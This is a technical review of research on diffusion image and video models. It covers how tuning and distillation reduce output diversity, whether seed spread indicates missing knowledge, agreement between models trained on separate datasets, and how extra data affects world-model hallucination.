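Tuning can make a model's outputs both less varied and less accurate. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested tuned versions of FLUX, an image model with public weights, on prompts that asked for many different faces, styles and layouts. With one tuning method, Flow-GRPO, the score for covering the requested styles fell from 0.179 to 0.044. Accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether pictures show the requested objects and attributes, fell from 0.663 to 0.517. In the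 paper's examples, tuned models also failed to draw Iron Man. These figures compare outputs across different prompts, not across seeds.

Other methods avoid most of the loss. SRPO, which Chen and colleagues also tested, raised style coverage to 0.234. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) trained a fast model for higher aesthetic scores and kept about 99% of its diversity across eight seeds. However, fast models often have less variety to begin with.

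### Distillation into a few steps

Distillation trains a fast "student" model to produce in about four steps what its "teacher" produces in dozens. A common version penalises the student for outputs that the teacher would rarely produce, but not for omitting outputs that the teacher does produce, so the student's outputs can become less varied with little penalty.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, measured how much diversity is lost in distillation. They generated ten images per prompt and scored diversity as 1 minus the images' average similarity. With embeddings from the image-recognition network DINOv3, the score was 0.242 for FLUX and 0.158 for a four-step distilled student. A similar measure for the video model Wan 2.1 fell from 0.50 to 0.34 after distillation.

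Most of the loss of diversity occurs in the first step. When Tang and colleagues replaced only that step in a model distilled from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with the teacher's steps over the same interval, diversity rose from 0.214 to 0.312, higher than the teacher's own 0.269. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) offers the explanation that distilled models settle the composition of a picture in a single step, while the original models take about 30% of their steps.

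Tang and colleagues then gave the student a set of learned constants that act only in the first step. For FLUX, these make up 0.002% of the denoiser's parameters, and training them required prompts, random noise and the teacher's output, but no photographs. The constants raised diversity by 48%, closing about 90% of the gap to the teacher. They are the same for every prompt and seed, so they can hardly store what particular subjects look like.

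This is hard to reconcile with the strong view that low spread means knowledge. On that view, distillation would have given the student model much more knowledge of ordinary subjects, and a few constants would have removed most of it. More plausibly, they changed how strongly the starting noise affects the picture. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) makes a related distinction between a model that gives similar pictures for one prompt and a model that has stopped producing some content altogether.

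### The measure and the number of samples

The measured size of a change in diversity depends on the embedding. The table shows how much diversity fell from teacher to student in Tang and colleagues' tests, on three measures. LPIPS compares visual features more directly than the other two.

| Model | DINOv3 | CLIP | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 35% | 36% | 18% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 20% | 9% | 6% |
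| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 17% | 14% | 4% |

Two measures of variety can rank the same models in opposite orders. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, a tuning method designed to preserve variety had higher DreamSim diversity than plain GRPO (0.407 against 0.387) but a lower Vendi score (31.5 against 33.8).

Some findings hold across embeddings. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) reports that real images were at least as varied as generated ones under all four embeddings it tried. Researchers can also choose an embedding to suit the question. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) uses one that largely ignores changes in lighting and colour. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) tests which embeddings agree with people's judgments of which image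 set is more varied.

The number of samples matters because a small set rarely contains every kind of output. If a model draws cats and dogs equally often, the true entropy is 1 bit, but the average estimate is 0.50 bits from two seeds, 0.78 from four and 0.92 from ten. The Vendi score can't exceed the number of samples, so its maximum for Ruan and colleagues' six seeds is 6. A score of 5 would be high for six images but low for 256. The average difference between pairs, which Tang and colleagues use, doesn't rise systematically with the number of samples, but it is still imprecise when the sample is small.

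All this makes raw values a poor basis for comparing models. *GRADE* (2024), which measured the entropy of attributes in pictures from 12 models, found that larger models produced less variety. *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (2024) similarly found that newer models had gained realism and accuracy while losing variety. Larger and newer models probably have learned more, but this does not show that low spread means knowledge. The prompt leaves open many of the attributes in *GRADE*, and a model that always fills them in the same way has missed part of what its training data could have taught it.

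### When spread does indicate ignorance

If only one output is correct, variation across outputs can be attributed to the model. Kang and colleagues' simulated balls meet this condition. A perfect model would continue a clip the same way on every seed, so any variation in the path beyond measurement error comes from the model.

When only one answer is correct, the variation between outputs gives a minimum error rate. If the most common output makes up a share m of the total, at least 1 − m of the outputs must be wrong. Suppose that over ten seeds the ball follows one path five times, a second three times and a third twice. At least five of the clips are wrong, whatever the correct path is. If all ten paths are identical, the minimum is zero, but all ten could still be wrong.

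Outputs can also vary because the input doesn't show the full state. A single frame of a ball doesn't show whether it is moving left or right, so a good model should sometimes generate each. Even when the input shows the full state and only one outcome is correct, variation proves only that the model is flawed. The cause could be a lack of suitable training clips, but it could also be a network that is too small or a poor sampler.

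"A cat doing something" is the opposite case. Suppose cats in the relevant footage sleep half the time, eat 30% of the time and jump 20% of the time. A perfect model would match these shares, with an entropy of 1.49 bits. A model that showed a sleeping cat on every seed would have zero entropy, and it would be the faulty one. Matching the entropy isn't enough either, since cats that swim, drive and fly in the same proportions would also give 1.49 bits. A more useful quantity is

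excess entropy = entropy of the model's outputs − entropy of the correct outputs

If this is positive or negative, the model's distribution is wrong, but a value of zero does not show that the distribution is right. For the ball, the second term is zero, so all the entropy is excess. For most prompts, the second term is unknown.

Mei and colleagues list randomness in the physical world among the sources of uncertainty, but their method treats all variation that remains after clarifying the prompt as epistemic. This is reasonable for the ball but not for the cat, because even a detailed prompt leaves the cat's colour and surroundings unspecified. The lion prompt combines both cases, and only variation in the species shows a gap in the model's knowledge.

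### Whether uncertainty divides into two kinds

Critics in statistics have long argued that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the modeller includes. A die roll looks random to someone who sees only the table, but much less so to someone who has measured how the die left the hand. Similarly, if a ball seen in a single frame is equally likely to be moving left or right, its direction has 1 bit of uncertainty, which a second frame would remove but more training clips would not.

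The split between uncertainty that more training data can reduce and uncertainty that it can't depends on the model's inputs. The usual reply to the objection that this makes the split arbitrary is to specify the inputs first. Once they are fixed, so is the correct distribution of outcomes, and its entropy is the part that more data can't reduce. This works well for a simulator but less well for text prompts, because the correct distribution for "a cat doing something" depends on whose intentions count. A vet and a cartoonist may want quite different clips.

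Another criticism is that the two parts are hard to estimate separately, because a model that lacks knowledge may also wrongly estimate how random the world is. This happened in Young's ensembles, where every member learned to give even odds on a fact it lacked, so missing knowledge looked like randomness. A correct posterior would avoid the problem, but nobody can compute one for a large video generator.

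The division also seems incomplete. Guidance, tuning and distillation change the spread of outputs without making the prompt clearer or supplying the missing subject. Network design can matter as much as data. Li and colleagues removed most of the error outside the training range by building arithmetic into the network, using the same training clips. If "epistemic" covered everything that a better model would remove, a high value would no longer show that a developer should collect more data.

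The most practical defence of the split is that it helps people decide what to do. If a prompt is vague about what a cat should be doing, the product can ask the user. If the training data contains no lions, the developer can add footage of them. Developers can check either diagnosis by trying the remedy, without settling the definitions first, although retraining a large model is expensive.

### Controls for a sound measurement

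A test that uses seed spread to check whether a model has learned lions should keep the sampler, the number of steps, and the guidance scale and its timing the same for every prompt, and keep any rewritten prompt fixed across seeds. Using the same set of starting noises for each prompt removes another source of difference. The guidance scale displayed for a distilled model can be misleading, because the scale used for its teacher can also affect diversity. Tang and colleagues ran a repaired student at a scale of 1, which means no guidance, but its diversity fell from 0.313 to 0.287 when they raised the scale used for the teacher during the repair from 1 to 10.

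The test also needs a baseline of familiar prompts with the same amount of detail, such as other large animals roaring in the wild. Suppose a model's outputs for the lion prompt are as varied as 2.8 equally common species, against 1.2 for familiar animals, and that preference tuning lowers these figures to 1.4 and 1.05. The tuned model's 1.4 is still well above its own baseline of 1.05, even though it is close to the original model's baseline of 1.2. Guidance and tuning may affect familiar and unfamiliar prompts differently, so comparing each model with its own baseline still gives only a rough ranking. World models need a further correction for how much the scene moves.

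Real images can serve as a second baseline. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) compares 256 real images per class with 256 images generated without guidance, then measures the diversity lost as guidance increases. Zhang and colleagues matched each caption with at least 20 similar real images and generated an equal number of images for every caption. Matching is harder for a rare concept because 20 suitable photographs may not exist.

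Researchers should state the number of samples and keep it the same for all prompts. Ten seeds are enough to notice that a model often switches between two animals, but not to catch rare errors reliably.

Finally, a model asked for lions can produce ten house cats that are as similar to each other as ten lions would be, so a person, or a classifier that reliably recognises lions in real photographs, has to check whether the outputs are correct.

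## Whether models trained on more data agree with one another

If models disagree because they lack data, they should agree more as their training sets grow. Researchers can test this by splitting a large image collection in two, training a model on each part and running both models from the same noise. The models share no training images, so similar outputs must come from statistics common to both parts or from the networks' design.

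### Denoisers trained on separate sets of faces

Kadkhodaie and colleagues ran this experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, which they reduced to 80 × 80 pixels. They trained pairs of denoisers on separate sets of 1 to 100,000 faces, after removing near-duplicates so that the same photograph couldn't appear in both sets. The networks had 7.6 million parameters and received no captions or labels.

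With up to 100 faces per set, each denoiser reproduced images from its own set almost exactly, so the two outputs showed different people. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled particular training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two denoisers turned the same noise into nearly the same face, which no longer resembled the images in either set.

A thousand greyscale faces at this resolution contain 6.4 million brightness values, slightly fewer than the network has parameters, while 100,000 faces contain 640 million. A parameter doesn't simply store one brightness value, but a network this small could hardly store copies of 100,000 faces. The network trained on 100,000 faces also had the same error on new faces as on its training faces at every noise level, whereas a denoiser trained on a single face did badly on all others.

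The result also held for photographs of bedrooms and for a second network design with only 700,000 parameters. In one exception, with a training set of 100,000 faces, two denoisers started from the same noise but diverged about halfway through and produced different people. Two models can therefore disagree on a particular seed even when both have learned the subject well, so comparing them on one seed reveals little about what they haven't learned.

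Kadkhodaie and colleagues divide a denoiser's error into variance, which depends on the images in the training set, and bias, which comes from the limits of the network and its training, whichever images are used. They define generalization as near-zero variance and call this definition "agnostic to model bias". Their experiment with faces measures only the variance.

### Agreement through copying

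Models can also agree because they copy the same training images. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2026, first released in 2023), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared models trained on the same data instead of separate sets. They ran two models from the same 10,000 samples of starting noise and counted how often a copy-detection network matched the two resulting images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, agreement was high with very little training data, fell as the data grew, and then rose again.

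At the low end, the reason is that the best possible denoiser for a small training set is just a weighted average of the training images. For a noisy canvas x, training images yᵢ and noise of standard deviation s, it is

D(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−|x − yᵢ|² / 2s²)

Suppose two training images are at squared distances of 1.0 and 1.2 from the canvas. With heavy noise, s = 1, their weights are about 52% and 48%, and the prediction is a blend. With light noise, s = 0.1, the closer image has 22,000 times the weight of the other, and the prediction is practically a copy of the closer image. The formula doesn't depend on the network, so all networks flexible enough to match it will copy the same image from the same noise.

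The two studies differ for small datasets because Zhang and colleagues' models copied from the same images, and so agreed, while Kadkhodaie and colleagues' models copied from different images, and so disagreed. With more data, the networks can no longer store every image, and when they agree again, it is on new images. Agreement is therefore evidence of generalization only if the models had separate training sets or someone has checked the outputs for copies.

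Diffusion models trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set largely agreed, even across different designs. Zhang and colleagues compared seven well-known models that differed in network design, training method and sampler, all sampled deterministically. Even the least similar pair produced matching pictures from 70% of the starting noises. The researchers also trained a new model on 50,000 pictures generated by an existing one. The two models matched on 80% of starting noises, although the new model's training data did not include the noises that had produced the pictures.

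### Fine detail lags behind

Two models can produce pictures that look the same and still differ in how they handle small amounts of noise. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, again trained pairs of denoisers on separate sets of CelebA faces. They added a chosen amount of noise to 200 clean images, rather than starting from pure noise, and compared how the two denoisers changed the noisy images.

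The two denoisers' results moved closer together during denoising when the noise was heavy, but moved apart when it was light. Denoisers trained on 100,000 faces each changed the image in nearly identical directions at a noise level of 1.0, but the directions had a similarity of only 0.55 (1 means identical) at a noise level of 0.001. With 1,000 training faces or fewer, the similarity at low noise fell towards zero.

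The earlier comparison of finished faces could not have revealed this, because Kadkhodaie and colleagues' main sampler stopped at a noise level of 0.05. But this has limited practical importance. Brightness runs from 0 to 1 here, so noise of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-level scale, and disagreement about such tiny changes can't turn one animal into another.

The lag may also arise because both denoisers do this task badly. Pavlova and Wei found that a denoiser trained on 100,000 faces barely improved images with a noise level of 0.05, and moved images with less noise further from the clean originals. The lag still shows that the amount of data denoisers need to agree depends on the level of detail.

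### Why large datasets lead to the same denoiser

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trace much of the agreement between models to two simple statistics, the average image and the covariance (how pixels vary together). Two large random samples of faces have nearly the same average and covariance, even if they share no faces.

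Their theory replaces the network with a linear denoiser, one that can only add up the noisy pixel values with fixed weights and a constant. Training images affect such a denoiser only through their average μ and covariance Σ. At noise variance σ², the best linear prediction for a noisy image x is

D(x) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(x − μ)

where I is the identity matrix. This is easier to follow one direction at a time. A direction is a pattern of pixels that change together, such as a face getting lighter while its background gets darker. Its eigenvalue λ is the variance of the training images along that pattern. If the noisy image lies some distance from the average along the direction, the denoiser keeps this fraction of the distance:

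λ / (λ + σ²)

With σ² = 1, the denoiser keeps 99% of the distance when the eigenvalue λ is 100, half when λ is 1 and 1% when λ is 0.01. Broad patterns usually have large eigenvalues, so the denoiser keeps them and removes most apparent fine detail as noise.

A real training set gives only an estimate of the covariance. Wang and colleagues show that the errors in this estimate have a simple effect on average. The denoiser behaves as if it had the exact covariance but a higher noise variance, κ (kappa), which they call the renormalized noise. For n training images,

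κ = σ² + (κ/n) × Σₖ λₖ / (λₖ + κ)

The sum over all directions is roughly the number of directions that stand out from the noise. If 400 directions have an eigenvalue of 1 and κ is 1, each contributes 0.5, so the sum is 200. With 1,000 training images, κ then exceeds σ² by 0.2, so an actual noise variance of 0.8 has the effect of 1. With 100,000 images, the difference is only 0.002, and the actual variance is 0.998.

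Higher effective noise pulls predictions towards the average image. At an actual noise variance of 0.8, a denoiser with the exact covariance would keep 56% of the distance from the average image along a direction with eigenvalue 1. A denoiser trained on 1,000 images keeps 50% on average. The share kept is almost unchanged along a direction with eigenvalue 100, but falls by about a fifth along one with eigenvalue 0.01. A small dataset should therefore produce pictures that are too smooth and too close to the average.

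### How far apart two linear models are

The renormalized noise describes the average over many possible training sets. Disagreement between models depends on the variance around that average. If v is the direction in which one measures the prediction, λᵥ is its eigenvalue and aₖ is the input's distance from the average image along direction k, the variance across training sets is approximately

κ² / (n − m) × λᵥ / (λᵥ + κ)² × Σₖ λₖaₖ² / (λₖ + κ)²

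The first factor sets the overall scale and falls as the dataset grows. The correction m, which is the sum of [λₖ/(λₖ + κ)]² over all directions, matters only when n is fairly small.

The middle factor depends on what one measures. It is largest when λᵥ equals κ, so the models disagree most about patterns whose natural variation is about as large as the noise. These are broad features, such as the outline of a face, early in sampling and fine details later.

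The last factor is larger for noisy images that lie far from the average along directions in which the training images vary a lot. For linear denoisers trained on 1,000 faces each, the disagreement that the theory predicted across noisy images had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual disagreement.

For a worked example, take two directions with an eigenvalue of 1, and let κ be 1. The input lies 2 units from the average along one of them, and we measure the prediction along the other. The factor for the measured direction is 1/(1 + 1)² = 0.25. The factor for the input is 1 × 2²/(1 + 1)² = 1. Since κ² is also 1, the variance is 0.25/(n − m), or about 0.25/n when n is large:

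| Training images | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0158 |
| 10,000 | 0.000025 | 0.0050 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000025 | 0.00158 |

A hundred times as much data makes the predictions ten times more consistent. With the earlier 400 directions, m would be 100, which raises the standard deviation at 1,000 images only slightly, to 0.0167. If we instead measure the prediction along the direction of the input's displacement, an extra term doubles the variance to about 0.5/n. Wang and colleagues leave this term out of their main formula because it is negligible for typical inputs, which are displaced along many directions at once.

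Finished pictures follow a similar pattern. When a deterministic sampler starts from very heavy noise, the linear model in effect multiplies the starting noise along each direction by √λ and adds the average image. If the noise is 1.5 along a direction with eigenvalue 4, the picture ends up 3 units from the average along that direction. Two models with nearly the same covariance therefore turn the same noise into nearly the same picture. The theory predicts that as n grows, the models will agree on broad patterns before fine ones, which fits the lag that Pavlova and Wei found.

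This also suggests why other kinds of generator don't agree in this way. A generative adversarial network learns a direct mapping from random numbers to pictures, and rotating the random numbers gives a different mapping that produces the same pictures equally often. Two training runs can therefore learn different mappings that are both correct. In a diffusion model, by contrast, the data determine a single right prediction for every noisy image.

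### Tests on real networks

Wang and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces at 32 × 32 pixels. From the same starting noise, all four models generated similar faces, which also resembled the linear prediction.

They then checked whether the shared statistics cause the agreement. They sorted the faces along one of the main directions of variation, rather than splitting them at random, and trained models on opposite ends. The two training sets had different averages, and the models agreed much less. Equally large datasets can therefore lead to different models if their basic statistics differ.

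In a larger series of tests, Wang and colleagues trained networks on separate sets of 300 to 30,000 images of faces, animals, churches, bedrooms and everyday objects. For faces at 64 × 64 pixels, networks trained on 1,000 or fewer images mostly copied them. With 3,000 or more, a model's outputs were no closer to its own training set than to the other model's.

With 3,000 training images, the generated faces looked like the average face, with smooth skin and plain backgrounds, as the theory predicts. The shortage of data made them vary too little in medium and fine patterns, a problem that disappeared at about 30,000 images.

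The theory was weaker at predicting disagreement between real networks. With 30,000 training faces per model, its ranking of 1,000 starting noises by expected disagreement had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual ranking. This is well above chance, and the prediction used only the dataset's covariance and size, but most of the variation remains unexplained. The networks also disagreed far more than the linear theory predicts. Larger datasets mainly reduced disagreement about broad patterns, while disagreement about medium and fine patterns stayed the same or grew over the range tested.

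Longer training can undo some of the agreement. When Wang and colleagues trained for 250,000 steps instead of 50,000, the networks' images first approached the linear prediction and then drifted away from it. During the drift, models trained on separate sets became less consistent with each other. Part of the agreement seems to arise because the networks have not yet learned much beyond the average and covariance of their training data.

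### Which noise the models have to share

In the experiment with faces, Kadkhodaie and colleagues mainly used a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, and their two models received the same fresh noise as well as the same starting noise. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, show that it is therefore incomplete to say, as people often do, that the two models turn the same starting noise into the same picture.

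Emmerling and colleagues varied the two sources of noise separately over 100 trials, using the original pair of models, each trained on 100,000 faces. The average similarity of the finished faces was 0.91 when the runs shared the injected noise and 0.02 when they didn't. The starting noise made little difference. With shared injected noise, the similarity was 0.93 when the starting noise was the same and 0.89 when it was different.

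This is because, at the original sampler's settings, each step keeps about 99% of the noise already in the canvas and adds enough new noise that the total falls by only 0.1%. If the denoiser separates noise from picture correctly, the total noise level after 500 steps is still 61% of its initial value, but less than 1% of the starting noise is left, so almost all the noise in the canvas was added during sampling. In Emmerling and colleagues' own 250-step runs, two canvases with different starting noise became almost identical within about 20 steps.

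The injected noise affects the finished face most in the middle of sampling. When Emmerling and colleagues replaced one fifth of the noise sequence at a time, changes in the first and last fifths had less effect than changes in between. Early on, the models predict something like an average face whatever the noise, and near the end the identity of the face is already settled.

This changes the description of the original result more than its main conclusion. A new sequence of injected noise is in effect a new seed, so even a single model would generate a different face from it. Agreement doesn't depend on injected noise. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also tested a deterministic sampler, and two networks trained on 20,000 bedroom images each still produced nearly identical rooms. Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used deterministic samplers too.

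The finding matters for measuring disagreement because even models that had learned the same thing would produce very different pictures if they shared only the starting noise and each sampler then added its own. The mutual-information measure avoids this problem in principle, but estimating it takes many samples from each model.

Another experiment by Emmerling and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the original account. They trained two models on non-overlapping sets of 500 butterfly pictures and used the standard DDPM sampler. The two models again produced highly similar images when given the same injected noise. In the experiment with faces, models trained on 1,000 images were still partly copying.

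One possible explanation is that the butterfly models stopped training before they could memorize anything. They went through their images 50 times, compared with 1,000 times for the face models. Emmerling and colleagues also describe the butterfly models as probably less capable, and don't report how close the generated butterflies were to the nearest training images. If the models had learned little more than what a typical butterfly looks like, they could agree without enough data to learn the subject well. High agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a training set is large enough.

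### Agreement on the wrong answer

Variance can fall to zero while bias remains. In the linear theory, suppose the training images are colour files of black-and-white photographs, so nothing in them varies along the directions that represent colour. The eigenvalues for those directions are zero, and the denoiser removes any colour from its input. Every training set of this kind leads to the same result, so the variance formula gives zero. Given a noisy picture of a red car, all the models would produce the same grey car, and training on more photographs of this kind wouldn't change that.

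Real networks have biases that large datasets don't remove. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a denoiser on 100,000 pictures of a single disk that varied only in the disk's size, its horizontal and vertical position, and the brightness of the disk and the background. When the noise is light, an ideal denoiser removes all of it except what changes those five properties. The network also left in noise that formed wavy patterns along the disk's edge and across the background. Its design favours such patterns, which help with photographs but not with plain disks. A second network trained on other disks would presumably make much the same mistake.

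Pavlova and Wei found a shared error of this kind in an even simpler setting. They trained three types of diffusion model on up to 100,000 points arranged in a flat spiral. Because they had constructed the spiral, they could calculate the correct denoising path for any point. All three types cut straight towards the centre instead of following the curve. Kang and colleagues' video models likewise didn't learn to extrapolate physical laws when trained on more clips from the same range.

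The experiments on separate training sets also cover a narrow range of content. Most of the models generate one kind of image, such as faces or bedrooms, at no more than 80 × 80 pixels, and they take no prompt. In each test, the model generates another example of what it trained on. Zhang and colleagues included models that take a class label, and these agreed when given the same label and noise. They also found some agreement on ImageNet, after lowering the threshold for a match from 0.6 to 0.4 because its images are more complex. But all of those labels had appeared in training, and the models had the same training data.

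One of Zhang and colleagues' tests suggests that the agreement may not extend to unfamiliar inputs. They had models trained on CIFAR-10 fill in missing parts of pictures. Convolutional networks still agreed with one another, and so did transformers, but agreement between the two types dropped noticeably. Zhang and colleagues suggest two possible causes but didn't test which is right. The filling-in method adds a calculation at each step, which might affect the two designs differently. Or the partly completed pictures might be out-of-distribution for the denoisers, and the two designs might extrapolate differently. If the second explanation is right, comparing models with different designs could expose gaps that copies of a single design would all fill in the same way.

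## Whether more data fixes rare concepts and unfamiliar scenes

Rare concepts and unfamiliar scenes are a harder test of what data can do than the experiments on agreement. Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination in world models, meaning a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen, is "primarily a data coverage problem". They think developers can prevent it by changing the training data, without changing the architecture. Their claim appears to conflict with Kang and colleagues' conclusion, from experiments with simulated balls, that scaling alone doesn't teach a video model to extrapolate.

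Both claims can be true, because "more data" can mean different things. To get a model to draw a thorny dolphin, a developer could add more data of the same kind, such as thousands more photographs of ordinary dolphins and thorny plants. The developer could also add pictures of thorny dolphins, or add new combinations of familiar parts, such as thorny cats and thorny fish, in the hope that the model learns to put thorns on a dolphin. Kang and colleagues added more data of the same kind with their larger datasets of moving balls, and new combinations with their extra sets of objects.

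### How a world model fails

Hansen and Wang built MMBench2, a dataset for which they control every recording and can run every simulator. It contains 427 hours of video (23 million frames) from 210 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking figures, mazes and arcade games. The recordings include expert behaviour, deliberately disturbed expert behaviour, random actions and human play. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten entirely, so they know exactly which tasks the model has not seen. However, all ten belong to families that also appear in the training data.

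They describe three types of failure:

- In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder distort the scene before the model has predicted anything. Given an unseen maze, they may put the agent and the goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of a maze from training.
- In action marginalisation, the model ignores the chosen action. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling actions between examples. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored.
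- In scene divergence, the predicted sequence drifts into impossible events, such as a Pong ball that jumps back into play when someone scores. They count a sequence as divergent if it is no more accurate than repeating the last real frame.

The maze is a clear case of substitution. It also shows a weakness of seed spread. The seed takes effect later, in the dynamics model, so every seed would start from the same wrong walls.

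### Three warning signals

Hansen and Wang propose three signals that need no labels and no extra training. The re-encoding residual decodes a predicted code ẑ into a frame, encodes that frame again and measures how far the result has moved:

residual = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

A code for a familiar scene should come back almost unchanged. Flow instability measures how much the predicted clean frame changes between steps in the second half of denoising. Seed variance measures how much the predicted next code differs between seeds given the same past frames and action. Hansen and Wang describe seed variance as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, a view close to that of Mei and colleagues.

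All three signals rise when a lot is moving, so Hansen and Wang divide each by m, the typical change in the code from one frame to the next. A seed variance of 0.20 in a scene with m = 0.4 then counts the same as 0.05 in a scene with m = 0.1.

They tested the signals on 9,000 new sequences from the 200 training tasks. They measured accuracy by PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. For brightness values between 0 and 1, this is

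PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

in decibels (dB), so higher is better. The rollout gain is the model's PSNR minus that of repeating the last frame. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the rollout gain, meaning that higher signals went with worse predictions. The table gives the AUROC, computed per task, for detecting two of the failures.

| Score | Actions ignored | Scene divergent |
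|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion (m) alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of frames per task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Scene motion alone detects divergence almost as well as the three signals. When little moves, a model can hardly do better than repeating the last frame, and dividing by a small m makes a signal large. A nearly still scene could therefore produce both a high signal and a "divergent" label, even if the model knows no less about it than about other scenes. This may explain some of the 0.80 correlation. Comparing only tasks with similar motion would show how much.

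The number of frames per task hardly predicts failure, but this is weak evidence against the coverage view because tasks need very different amounts of video. A swinging pendulum looks much the same in every frame, while an exploration game keeps showing new places. Hansen and Wang's maps of four tasks, which plot where an agent or object went during training, are better evidence. The re-encoding residual is highest in the places it rarely visited, especially near the edges. The residual was also about three times as high on the ten unseen tasks (3.86) as on ten of the training tasks (1.33).

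### Balanced sampling and fifty new recordings

The first remedy is to sample the existing data more evenly. Choosing frames at random yields far more from the long Atari games than from the short robot tasks. Hansen and Wang continued training with every task equally likely to be sampled, for 30,000 steps each on the encoder-decoder pair and the dynamics model. The rollout gain on the training tasks improved by 0.88 dB, or about 18% less squared error.

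Part of the 0.88 dB gain could come from the extra training. Hansen and Wang report a gain of 0.42 dB when they balanced the sampling only for the encoder and decoder, and 0.68 dB when they balanced it only for the dynamics model. If the two effects of balancing add up, extra training with ordinary sampling would have given 0.42 + 0.68 − 0.88 = 0.22 dB, and balancing would account for the other 0.66 dB.

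Balanced sampling changes the proportions of the training data but adds no new mazes, and it didn't help with the ten unseen tasks, where the rollout gain went from −12.44 to −12.52 dB.

For the second remedy, Hansen and Wang recorded 50 trajectories for each unseen task and fine-tuned the model on them, together with recordings from ten familiar tasks. They compared several ways of choosing the actions in the new trajectories. In the curiosity method, the model predicts the results of several possible action sequences, and the simulator runs the one with the highest re-encoding residual. The task score, from 0 to 1, measures how well a planner performs when it uses the world model to choose actions. Random actions without planning score 0.118.

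| New recordings | Reconstruction (dB) | Rollout gain (dB) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.21 | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| No actions taken | 34.74 | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.81 | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 36.05 | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert | 35.86 | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.11 | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | 37.91 | +4.02 | 0.390 |

A rise from 17 to 36 dB reduces the typical pixel error from about 14% of the brightness range to less than 2%. This is strong evidence that a small amount of suitable data can correct a model's reconstruction of an unfamiliar scene. The improvement depended on fine-tuning the encoder and decoder. When Hansen and Wang fine-tuned only the dynamics model on random actions, reconstruction stayed at 17.21 dB and the rollout gain at −11.29 dB.

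The task scores are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on recordings without actions doubled the reconstruction figure but lowered the planner's scores. This may be because such recordings teach the model little about what actions do. The drop may also come from the policy from which the planner starts its search, which is trained to imitate recorded behaviour. If fine-tuning also updated that policy, the policy would have learned to propose doing nothing, and the drop would be weak evidence about the world model.

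Each score averages only three attempts per task, so the gap between 0.325 for curiosity data and 0.362 for expert data is uncertain. On the ten familiar tasks, the combined recordings scored 0.308, below the 0.384 from human play alone.

### Scenes that broad data already covers

Hansen and Wang also tested four encoder-decoder pairs that other developers had trained on datasets several orders of magnitude larger. Their own pair reconstructed familiar tasks at 38.29 dB and unseen ones at 17.34 dB. The pair from the video model Wan 2.1 scored 36.45 dB and 36.62 dB, and the largest gap between the two sets of tasks for any of the four pairs was 0.93 dB.

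"Familiar" and "unseen" describe Hansen and Wang's training set, so there was little reason to expect a gap between the two for the other four. The overall quality of the reconstructions is more informative. Wan's pair reconstructed all these simulated scenes well, probably without having trained on them, so broad data can cover scenes that nobody deliberately included. But this comparison tests only whether a maze's walls stay in place, which is easier than predicting what happens when an agent runs into one.

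*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), which introduced the design that Hansen and Wang's model follows, also tests prediction. A world model trained on the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape, did badly when it started from frames of the Nether, the game's underworld. In a later experiment, the model also trained on Nether video without any record of the player's actions. It had learned the effects of actions only in the Overworld, but its response to them carried over to the Nether. The video had made the Nether's scenery familiar, and the model could then combine that scenery with actions it already knew.

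The evidence from real driving is less precise. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites GenAD, which was trained on more than 2,000 hours of driving video from around the world and worked on driving datasets it hadn't trained on. The survey treats this as proof that varied data lets a model handle types of scene it has never seen. But an unseen dataset may consist largely of familiar kinds of road.

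### Model size and design

Hansen and Wang trained one size of model on simulated tasks, and they say that larger models and real robots remain to be tested. Their experiments show that data coverage matters a great deal, but not whether it matters more than architecture, because they didn't vary the architecture.

Other studies have held the data fixed and changed the model. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) used 26 Atari games. When each model learned a single game, making it larger helped in some games and hurt in others. When one model learned all 26, increasing its size beyond a certain point improved results on every game. All the games were in the training data, so these results concern how well a model uses the data it has, not how it behaves outside that data.

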